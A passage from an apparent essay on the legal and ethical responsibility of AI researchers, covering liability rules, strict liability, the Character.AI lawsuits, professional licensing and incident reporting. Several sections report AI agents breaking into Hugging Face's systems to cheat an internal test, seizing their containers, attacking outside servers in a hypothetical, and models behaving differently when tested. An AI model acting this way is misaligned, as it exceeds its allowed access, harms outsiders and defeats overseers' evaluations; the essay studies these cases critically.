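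Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. He replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His reply is more a frank description of the job than a defence of staying. Stanciuc infers that Hubinger accepts the argument Coxon rejected, that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least about the danger.

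Both men may have chosen well. If Anthropic never replaced Coxon, it would have one fewer person making its models stronger, whereas if it never replaced Hubinger, it would have one fewer working on the problem he says nobody has solved. But this assumes the company listens to its safety staff, and the evidence from across the industry is mixed. Researchers at OpenAI raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra in testing, and the company shelved it. The two employees who warned about monitoring were also careful and well placed to raise concerns, but their warnings made no difference.

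Coxon's choice also rests on assumptions. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he accepted that his departure alone would not slow anyone down, so its value, if it had any, lay in what other people did afterwards. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Four days later, Amodei published his essay on slowing the pace. Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* reports that members of Congress called for new safety laws and for holding AI companies liable. The order of events doesn't show that Coxon caused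 any of this, because the Hugging Face incident had already alarmed people.

A company may also change course because it fears losing staff. When OpenAI paused in August, several people who had led its safety work had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety charity called Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That is one observer's opinion, but if he is right, researchers are harder to replace than the argument for staying assumes. But leaving can backfire. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that would take safety more seriously, which added another competitor to the AI race.

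Some people would think Coxon was right to leave even if his departure had changed nothing. On this view, a person who takes part in a reckless project is complicit in it even if it would have gone ahead without her, just as someone who holds a ladder for burglars is complicit even if someone else would have held it. But complicity requires that the project is wrong, which the researchers who stay dispute. It also depends on what a person contributes. Holding the ladder is different from being in the house to stop the others from hurting anyone. A pre-training researcher is more like the person holding the ladder, and an evaluator is more like the person in the house, provided that she really can block a release.

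The companies use the same argument about each other. In December 2026 OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had lost ground by pausing without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. They proposed common standards so that the more cautious companies would not fall behind. This is a better response than racing because it tries to change the situation that makes the excuse available. Coxon asked researchers to do something similar on a smaller scale. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying they should "call for different conditions" instead of telling themselves that it is happening anyway.

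The greatest weakness of the argument for staying is that it applies however dangerous a project becomes, because there will usually be someone less careful who would take the job. A conscientious researcher who relies on it should therefore decide in advance what would make her leave, such as executives overruling a safety case or ending the monitoring of a run, and tell a colleague who will remind her.

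## Which excuses the law accepts, and from whom

A researcher who stays in her job may one day have to defend her work in court. Judges will ask whether she or her employer broke a particular rule, rather than whether she was responsible in general, so an excuse that defeats one claim may fail against another. Most of these rules also apply mainly to companies, so an excuse may matter much more to an employer than to the researcher who wrote the reward function.

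### "The system acted on its own"

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants in civil suits from asserting "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The rule applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI alleged to have caused the harm. That wording does not limit the rule to companies, so a researcher sued personally would also lose the defence.

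The ban is narrow. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others (their share of the blame). In the server case, the company could argue that the accounting firm's records were already corrupt before the agent arrived, or that nobody could have expected an agent in training to attack an outsider. It could also argue that the firm had ignored a known security hole for a year. If a jury put 20% of the fault on the firm for this, the firm's damages would fall by 20%. The ban would only stop the company from arguing that the agent was a separate actor and should take the blame itself.

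In 2024, Air Canada argued that its website chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes commentary by law firms, suggests that American courts would probably have done the same without AB 316. If so, the statute's main effect is to spare plaintiffs from having to argue the point. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the statute more ambitiously, as a guardrail that will hold up as the technology develops.

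Matthias could accept AB 316, because he argued only that the machine's makers could not predict it, not that the machine was to blame. A defendant can still put much of that argument to a jury as evidence about foreseeability. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that autonomy still protects people in this indirect way. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons, and the user's request was too general to show that she intended or expected the copying. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat the system's goals and safeguards as evidence about the people who chose them. In the case of the server agent, a court would examine why anyone rewarded repairs without checking who had caused the damage.

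### "We took reasonable care"

Foreseeability matters most in negligence, the usual claim when someone causes harm by accident. According to an analysis of AB 316 for the California Legislature, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was the actual and proximate cause of an injury that left her with damages. A breach is an actual cause if the injury would not have happened without it. It is a proximate cause if it is connected closely enough to the injury for the law to impose liability.

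Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of caution that a reasonable person would have used. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. A precaution seldom removes a risk completely, so it is more accurate to use the amount by which it lowers P.

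Suppose an open route in the server case creates a 2% chance that the agent will damage an outsider's machine, with an average loss of $3 million. The company could give the agent a local copy of the software it needs and close the route. It could then also have a person approve every command.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of damage | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local copy of the software | $20,000 | Falls from 2% to 0.2% | $54,000 |
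| Approval of every command | $250,000 | Falls from 0.2% to 0.1% | $3,000 |

Under this test, the company is negligent if it leaves the route open, but it does not have to pay for the approvals. It makes no difference that the $20,000 would come out of its own budget and that the $54,000 would mostly benefit strangers.

The test is only as reliable as the estimates it uses. Suppose the agent might also, very rarely, do $100 billion of damage to something like a power grid, and that the approvals would halve this risk as well. If the chance of such a disaster is one in 100,000, the approvals reduce the expected loss by a further $500,000, and the company should pay for them. If it is one in ten million, they reduce it by only $5,000 more. Nobody can currently tell these two probabilities apart by testing. Judges usually ask juries what a reasonable person would have done, without making them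 do this arithmetic, but the jury still has to form some view of how likely the harm was.

The calculation also differs for an individual. The researcher can't spend $250,000 of her employer's money, so it would be unreasonable to expect her to hire people to approve commands. But telling the manager that nobody has checked the network takes only a few minutes, and leaving out a precaution that easy is careless even when the risk is small.

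### "We did not intend it"

Lack of intent does not excuse negligence, which is about carelessness, but it is a much better defence to a criminal charge. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. The researcher in the server case intended her agent to repair practice machines and did not intend anyone to enter the accounting firm's server. She therefore did not commit this crime, however careless she was.

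The agent can't supply the missing intent. OpenAI's agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. That would be damning evidence against a human hacker, but the state can't prosecute an AI system. Mike Masnick reports on Techdirt that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in August 2026 that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the hacking law. He adds that it is hard to work out which person. Someone who sends an agent into an account she knows she may not enter would have trouble blaming the agent. But if she gave it an innocent task and it broke in somewhere by itself, a person may have done the accessing without anyone having intended it.

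Some lawyers think courts could be more flexible about intent. Another article on Mondaq summarises a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who point out that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a given legal purpose: how far it went beyond its instructions, whether it persisted despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard it is to explain, and where it was used. The law would then attribute the conduct to people or companies, not to the system. No court has adopted these factors as a test. They seem better suited to deciding whether a company should pay damages than whether an engineer should go to prison, because an agent's persistence may show that its developers trained it to persist, but not that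 any of them wanted a break-in.

Some crimes require only recklessness, which means being aware of a serious risk and disregarding it. The safety driver in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to one such crime in Arizona, endangerment. An engineer who restarted an agent next to a hospital's network, knowing that it had already seized control of its container, might therefore be in more danger from a charge of this kind than from the hacking law. Deliberate ignorance is also a poor defence, because American courts often treat a person who strongly suspects something and takes care not to confirm it as if she knew it.

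Representative Ro Khanna proposed going further in September 2026, saying that anyone creating an AI that does illegal things "should either face liability or criminal sanction", according to the Los Angeles Times. Criminal sanction could be reasonable for people who knew about a danger and ignored it. But if creating the AI were enough for a conviction, a junior engineer could become a criminal because of something she had no reason to expect, which is much harsher than making her employer pay.

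### The case for strict liability

When no crime has been committed, the injured party usually has to prove negligence. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, written soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this may be too difficult when nobody knows what reasonable care is. If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable, even if it had chosen and trained her carefully. An AI agent is not an employee and has no legal duties of its own, so Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. It would first have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing such a model. Even developers can't verify that a model is aligned, and the defendant holds most of the evidence.

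Weil thought Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI was unreasonable to relax its models' safeguards, but he was not sure it would succeed. The evidence published in August makes a negligence claim look stronger than he expected. A jury could find it careless to resume the tests in July with the same shared service that agents had just taken over, even without a complete theory of AI safety. But this evidence is public because OpenAI chose to publish it, which supports Weil's point about who holds the evidence. Someone harmed by a more secretive company might never learn enough to sue, although a court could order the company to hand over documents once a suit had started.

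Weil's remedy is strict liability, which courts already impose on blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. These activities remain dangerous even when people do them carefully, and whoever carries them on must pay for any harm their characteristic danger causes. Weil would add frontier AI development to the list. He did not find OpenAI's precautions obviously careless, but they still failed.

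Treating an AI system like an employee would be less effective than strict liability, as Weil shows by comparing the system to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resemble the rough bouncer because they were pursuing the score the company had asked for. An agent that had picked up an unintended goal during training would resemble the jealous one. The company might then escape liability in the case that worries safety researchers most, whereas strict liability would cover both kinds of harm.

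Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make developers liable however careful they had been. The bills cover cases where an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and no user or intermediary intended it or was negligent. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill with a much higher threshold. It covers frontier models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and applies only if one causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars of property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. The accounting firm would get nothing under it, and Hugging Face probably wouldn't either. The bill makes the companies that train or control these models liable, so it offers no new way to sue the researchers who work for them.

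The most serious weakness of strict liability is that it may lead companies to hold back products that would do more good than harm overall. A company that sells a useful model keeps only part of its value, because customers, patients and other companies get much of the rest, but under strict liability it has to pay for all of the harm. Surgery, for comparison, is dangerous even when surgeons are careful, but the law generally makes them pay only for negligence, partly because people want them to keep operating.

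Strict liability might also discourage testing. A break-in during an internal test is fairly easy to trace to the company that ran the test, while a fraud can be much harder to trace to a model that thousands of people have used and modified. A company might then find it cheaper to test less and let the harm happen later, among its customers. Under strict liability, a court also doesn't have to decide whether a developer was careful, so researchers learn less from the case about what careful development requires. In a negligence trial, the jury has to consider whether someone should have closed the route used in the break-in.

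The more common objection is political. The *Los Angeles Times* quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warning lawmakers "not [to] smother American innovation" and saying the country could lose the race to China. That is a reason to consider the drawbacks of any rule, but it doesn't show why strangers should bear the losses instead of the companies. A more specific worry is that a developer can't control what everyone does with its model. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar complaint when he vetoed an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He said it did not distinguish enough between different kinds of use.

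These objections are weakest when an agent escapes during training or internal testing. The developer controls everything about the run, and the victim is a stranger who gains nothing from it, like the neighbour of someone who keeps a tiger. The objection about benefits is much stronger for products on general sale, where customers choose the task and often supervise it. So there is a good case for strict liability when a system escapes its developer's control, but a weaker one for making developers pay for all the harm their models cause.

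### Who pays

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), employers normally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. This largely solves the problem of many hands within one company. The accounting firm has to prove that the negligence of some employee of the company caused the damage, but it matters little to the firm how the blame is divided among the researcher, her colleague and the manager. The division matters more if some of them worked for a contractor.

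The doctrine doesn't excuse the employee, who is generally liable if she carelessly injures someone, even while doing her job. The victim can sue both her and the company, but few victims sue her because the company has more money. If the researcher did have to pay, California's Labor Code would generally require her employer to reimburse losses directly caused by doing her job. This protection, called an indemnity, applies even if she was following unlawful instructions, unless she believed at the time that they were unlawful.

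Other places have protected employees less. In 1957 the House of Lords held that an English lorry driver who had carelessly run into his own father had to repay his employer for the damages. Insurers later agreed not to enforce such claims in ordinary cases. A researcher's financial risk can therefore depend on where she works and what her employer's insurer chooses to do, which have little to do with how careful she was.

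Companies also use indemnities against each other. A large developer may require a small customer to cover any claims that arise from the developer's model. Under AB 316, the small company can't argue in court that the model acted on its own, even if the company had little idea how it worked. The contract may therefore determine who bears the loss. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void such clauses when they require others to cover a frontier developer.

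A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of liability does little to deter it from risking greater damage. Weil suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance, starting before they release a model. For risks too large to insure, he wants courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents, in proportion to the disaster that the company risked. A company might then pay far more than it cost Hugging Face to clean up after a break-in. Whether that is fair depends on how well a court can estimate a disaster that didn't happen, and the same difficulty made negligence hard to apply. Jordi Weinstock, who compared AI systems to dogs in Harvard Magazine, suggests industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds for harm by agents that nobody can trace to an owner.

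### The founders of Character.AI

The best-known attempt to hold individual AI developers liable is the litigation over Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a language model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to one of the characters and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, both founders and Google that October.

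She alleged in her complaint that Google had refused in 2021 to release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that the founders set up their own company partly to get round that refusal. She also alleged that the founders had "personally coded and designed a substantial portion" of the Character.AI model. Her claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

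In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) go ahead, despite the defendants' motions to dismiss. A judge assumes at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the founders did. Conway accepted that the defendants could owe a duty of care because they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. The condition of control would help a junior researcher, who may foresee a risk she cannot control.

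The judge also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. The judge was not prepared to accept this defense so early in the case, but she left the question open.

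Garcia accused Google of aiding the company's wrongdoing, which requires proof that Google actually knew about it, not just that it carelessly failed to find out. The judge thought that Google's knowledge could plausibly be inferred from its own employees' research into the dangers of such models. Safety research can therefore become evidence against the company that paid for it. This gives a cynical executive a reason not to commission any, although in a negligence claim the failure to investigate can itself be the fault.

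The founders' main argument was that a Florida court had no power over them, since they did not live or do business there. Garcia replied that the company was their "alter ego". Shareholders are normally not liable for a company's debts. To overcome that protection, she had to show that the founders dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this caused the injury. Judge Conway found that the allegations could conceivably support this. She refused to dismiss the founders for the time being, gave Garcia time to gather evidence, and allowed the founders to raise the objection again after 90 days.

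Parents in Texas made a similar argument about both founders, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders can be sued in Texas for harming children, parents argue* (2025), and said the men had controlled the company partly by designing and coding its product. This argument would be hard to make about an ordinary researcher, who may have written much of the code but doesn't control the company. However, a court in her home state would not need the alter-ego theory, because it would already have jurisdiction over her and could consider whether she herself had been negligent.

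No court reached that point with the founders. One of them asked again to leave the Florida case in August 2025, and Garcia was still opposing him in December (Law360, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). The parties settled the next month. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the agreement covered the company, both founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public, so outsiders can't tell whether either founder paid anything. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it. A joint statement described a settlement in principle of all the families' claims over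 injuries to minors (Legal Newsline, *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*).

Kentucky also tried to hold the founders liable in January 2026, when its complaint, Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, named both men alongside the company. The claims, which State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats* summarises, rely on consumer-protection and privacy law, so the state is accusing them of running and marketing a product unlawfully, not simply of building a model that behaved badly.

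Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026 (Dupré 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). State attorneys general have asked the bankruptcy judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before the company sells its data (Law360, *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*). Anyone who sues the company now may have difficulty collecting, which makes founders and large partners more attractive defendants but doesn't make salaried employees much more attractive.

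### An engineer who went to prison

There seems to be no public report from 2026 of a lawsuit or criminal charge against an AI researcher, other than a founder or executive, over harm caused by an AI system. That doesn't prove researchers are legally safe, since nobody has tested the question in court and some disputes settle privately. But the practical risk of having to pay damages for an honest mistake appears to be low.

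Someone who deceives people on purpose faces a different risk. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer rather than an executive, helped to develop software that detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and reduced its pollution until the test ended. On the road, the cars emitted far more than American law allowed. Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2016, and in August 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager who had helped to mislead regulators, received seven years that December.

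None of the excuses available in the server case would have helped Liang. The software did what its designers wanted, so he could not call its behaviour unforeseeable or unintended. He was one of many people involved and was working for his employer, but neither fact is a defence for someone who knowingly takes part in a conspiracy. An employer can sometimes pay an engineer's damages, but the engineer has to serve any prison sentence herself.

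The closest equivalent in AI would be a researcher who trained a model to behave well only when it detected an official test, or who falsified safety results before they went to a regulator. A model might also learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, as some already do to a degree. Discovering this would not put the researcher who trained the model in Liang's position, but she would come much closer to it if she then gave the regulator only the good results.

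## Whether codes, licences and blame make engineers act more safely

James Liang's prison sentence may deter engineers from joining a fraud, but the researcher, her colleague and the manager in the server case only failed to check something. Victims seldom sue salaried employees, so the law gives people like them little personal reason to check. Codes of ethics call for care, but an engineer can usually ignore them and keep her job. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposed giving the duty of care some force by making AI engineering a licensed profession, like medicine.

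### Sharma's plan

Under Sharma's proposal, engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. A federal board of engineers and members of the public would decide what counts as AI engineering and who is qualified to do it. The board and the professional associations would write technical and ethical standards, which Sharma wants to be much more detailed than the ACM's Code. Her model is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to draft and test. Engineers who broke the standards could be fined, put on probation or lose their licences. Injured people could also sue them for malpractice, though Sharma expects employers to pay for the insurance.

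A profession can also decide in advance who is responsible for a team's work. In 1981 a walkway collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The main engineer had approved an unsafe design change without checking it. He argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part, but a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma suggests the same rule for whoever gives final approval to an AI product. If the manager in the server case had known she would be responsible for everything, she would probably have asked about the network. This rule is more practical than Floridi's default of full responsibility for everyone, because it applies to one person, who knows about the responsibility and can refuse to sign.

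Sharma also wants to protect engineers from their employers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would make her treat them negligently, and an AI engineer could similarly refuse an order that broke her profession's standards. Sharma repeated the proposal in October 2026, after the summer's break-ins, when Gosier (2026) interviewed her for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*. She said engineers could then dissent from an order "without having to resign".

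A professional standard that required monitoring might have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring tests, because they could have cited a rule instead of asking for a favour. But a licence doesn't stop a company from dismissing someone for raising a concern and giving another reason. Engineers would also need a law against retaliation, and California's current one leaves out many of them.

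The plan also has a gap for frontier models. Sharma would exempt research from licensing on the grounds that people in research labs are not building systems for the public, just as doctors who study new treatments in a lab are not practising medicine. She leaves the board to decide whether testing a model counts as engineering. Unless the board covered training runs and internal tests, the plan would miss the incidents that have caused the most alarm, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Medicine is also a poor precedent for the exemption, since researchers normally need an ethics committee's approval before they try a drug on people.

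### How malpractice differs from ordinary negligence

Choi (2024) explains in *AI Malpractice* that malpractice differs from ordinary negligence in who sets the standard of care, and that the standard is neither higher nor lower. In an ordinary negligence case, jurors can hear what other companies do and still decide that the whole industry is careless. In a malpractice case, they decide only whether the defendant departed from the customary practice of her profession. Experts tell them what that practice is, and jurors may not second-guess it. An engineer can also follow a minority practice if a respectable school of thought supports it.

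In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge who later wrote the formula for negligence, heard a case about two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. A radio would have warned the crews, but few tug owners supplied one. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If he had judged them by the industry's custom, they might well have won.

Sharma defends deference to custom as a protection for diligent engineers, because jurors may assume that a bad result means bad work even when the error was unavoidable. That protection is valuable, but it would also cover engineers who follow a custom that is too lax. David Robinson complained that OpenAI's normal level of care was too low. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an earlier account of the plan, says that independent engineers would set the standards, not corporate interests. But few engineers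 outside the leading companies have worked on a frontier training run.

American courts would have to change their approach for any of this to happen. Tobey observed in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018) that they had almost universally refused to treat software engineers as professionals who can commit malpractice. Sharma thinks they will keep refusing until engineers need licences. Choi thinks licences are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that courts should look at the nature of the work.

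### Choi's doubts about AI engineers

Choi supports a professional standard for ordinary software developers but is less sure about people who build AI models. He thinks courts should defer to an occupation only when the work requires a lot of judgment because the science is uncertain, some bad outcomes are unavoidable even when people work competently, and society needs the service anyway. Surgery is an example.

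AI meets the condition about bad outcomes. But Choi wrote in 2024 that society did not yet depend on AI as it does on software, and he thought building a model left less room for judgment than writing a program. A team typically picks a familiar learning algorithm, adjusts a few settings and prepares the data. It can then measure how often the model is right about examples it hasn't seen. Choi therefore expects experts to agree on good practice for much of this work, which would let juries apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

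Sharma reports that Choi is sceptical because the field is young and has no consensus, and replies that these are reasons to create a profession. This doesn't answer *AI Malpractice*, which argues nearly the opposite, that if experts are going to agree, nobody needs a special rule to protect their disagreements.

A better reply is that Choi's description fits an X-ray classifier better than it fits an agent. The researcher in the server case had to invent a reward, and her colleague had to decide what the agent could reach. They could not have learned from an accuracy score that the agent might sabotage machines. Choi himself says that a generative system's output is much harder to validate. So the work probably requires more judgment than he allows, which supports Sharma's case. Choi's condition about social need is harder for her to meet, because hardly anyone yet relies on the next, more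 dangerous model, even though many people rely on current AI products.

Choi prefers strict liability for now, and a reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, agrees with him. He compares AI to early aviation. In 1938 an influential summary of American law classed flying as "ultrahazardous" because aeroplanes were hard to control, could do serious harm and were not yet an essential means of transport. Choi thinks the law can become more lenient once a dangerous technology is both common and necessary. But strict liability would fall mainly on companies, so it wouldn't give individual researchers the protection Sharma wants for them.

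### Settled practices, closed shops and engineers abroad

Sharma argues that a profession can begin by prohibiting the worst conduct. Critics often tell her that AI has no settled practices for a board to enforce, but she says some practices are already plainly wrong. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. One review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use, and researchers who studied these tools found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them. Sharma adds that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work.

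This argument is convincing for the pandemic tools, but experts on frontier models disagree much more about what would make a training run safe enough to continue. A board could still write some useful minimum rules without settling that disagreement. For example, it could forbid engineers from restarting a test behind a barrier that agents have just broken through, unless the engineers add another barrier. OpenAI's restart on 7 July would have broken that rule.

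Another worry is that licensing boards protect the people who already have licences. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and some of the requirements are hard to defend. Cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Medical boards have also been slow to discipline doctors. In an interview with Fordham, Sharma called the worry about anticompetitive boards "very valid". She would fund the board properly, draw half its members from outside the practising profession, and let a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards.

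These measures might prevent ordinary protectionism, but they would do less about the shortage of independent experts. Most people who know how frontier models are trained work for one of a few companies, and many own shares in their employer. The outside members would have to rely on what these people told them.

Engineers might also move to countries that don't require a licence. Sharma's closest reply is to a related complaint, that licences would discourage innovation. She told Fordham that she thinks of innovation as discovery and doesn't mind if fewer products reach the market as long as research stays free. This may reassure academic researchers, but it gives a company no reason to keep its engineers in California. She also told Gosier that the United States won't slow down unless rival countries agree to do the same, partly because comparable models are coming out of China. The same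 problem affects any licence that slows American development. Congress could require a licensed engineer to approve every model sold in the United States, wherever its makers live. That would remove much of the reason to leave, but it wouldn't prevent an accident during training abroad.

### What happened to licences for software engineers

Texas has already tried licensing software engineers. According to Communications of the ACM, the state has restricted the title "engineer" since 1937, and in June 1998 its Board of Professional Engineers added software engineering to the specialities it licensed. Opponents soon tried to stop this with a 1999 bill that would have suspended the new licences until the board had acted on an advisory committee's recommendations, according to the text published by the Texas Legislature.

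The Texas board asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, to help with an examination. The ACM's council voted against licensing in May 1999, and the association withdrew from work on the examination. *Not Now, Not Like This*, in *Communications of the ACM*, explains why. The board said it wanted to assure public safety, but the ACM's advisers concluded that no test could show that someone would never write a dangerous program. The scheme also covered only consultants, leaving out the employees of companies that made safety-critical systems, who were most likely to affect public safety.

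The ACM stayed on a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society for another year and withdrew in June 2000, when its council decided that the committee had become too concerned with licensing. The ACM (2002) later explained that candidates would have had to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with software. It also feared that the public would take a licence as a guarantee of reliable software, which nobody knew enough to give. Critics of licensing at Rice University praised the association for this in Communications of the ACM. They had renamed their "software engineering" course "software construction" to avoid the rules.

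A national examination for software engineers began in 2013. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that only 81 candidates took it in five sittings, and that the examiners would stop offering it after April 2019.

This is only weak evidence against Sharma, because most software engineers could do their jobs without the licence, while hers would be compulsory for anyone who builds commercial AI products, including employees. The ACM's worry about false assurance is more serious. Sharma rightly replies that no profession's standards prevent every error. But people have long experience of which training makes a surgeon safer, and nobody has comparable evidence about what an engineer should study to contain an AI agent.

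### Does reading a code change what developers do?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the ACM's Code directly. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked each to imagine starting work as a lead developer at an invented company. About half read that the company had strong ethical standards. The rest read that its culture was based on the ACM's Code, and they saw a short version of the Code with a link to the full text.

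Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". The scenarios covered topics such as collecting users' data, being honest with a customer and reporting a problem. In one, the developer could take work home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario, for either students or professionals.

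In one vignette, which resembled the Volkswagen case, participants chose whether to write software that could cheat a test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the Code and 21 of the 56 who did not would have written the software. It is alarming that so many chose this, although they were answering a questionnaire and faced no penalty from a regulator.

The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would probably have missed even a fall from 40% to 25% in the share willing to cheat. It also measured what people said they would do after reading a code once, not what they do after working for years among colleagues who take it seriously. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and others that found no effect.

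Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any of the stories, and none of those 19 would have written the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to write it. Knowing about a real case may make people more careful, as McNamara and colleagues suggest. But students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, or they may have known which answer would look bad. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the same comparison wasn't possible for professionals.

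These results support Stieb's doubt that ideas about responsibility change practice. But McNamara and colleagues also describe an older study of computer abuse at work, in which codes had little effect and a tendency to deny responsibility had a larger one. This fits Gotterbarn's view that people who don't feel responsible are less careful. If both are right, changing how engineers think about their jobs may matter more than giving them another code.

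### Blame and the reporting of mistakes

Sharma would say that a code without penalties was likely to fail. She expects the threat of malpractice suits to make engineers stay well within the rules. But doctors have faced this threat for generations, and when Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies for the medical journal *JAMA* in 2020, most found no significant link between a greater risk of malpractice claims and better care. Insurers pay most of the damages and few injured patients sue, so a doctor may see little connection between how careful she is and her chance of facing a claim.

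Fear of blame can also stop people from reporting mistakes that others could learn from. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place a few weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

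The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report such incidents, but they had reason not to trust it because it could also punish them. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have since sent well over a million reports. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that gave air traffic controllers similar protection, and their reports rose from fewer than 20 a year to more than 900.

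The increase in reports shows that people had known about many problems and kept quiet. It doesn't prove that reporting made flying safer, since aircraft and training were improving as well.

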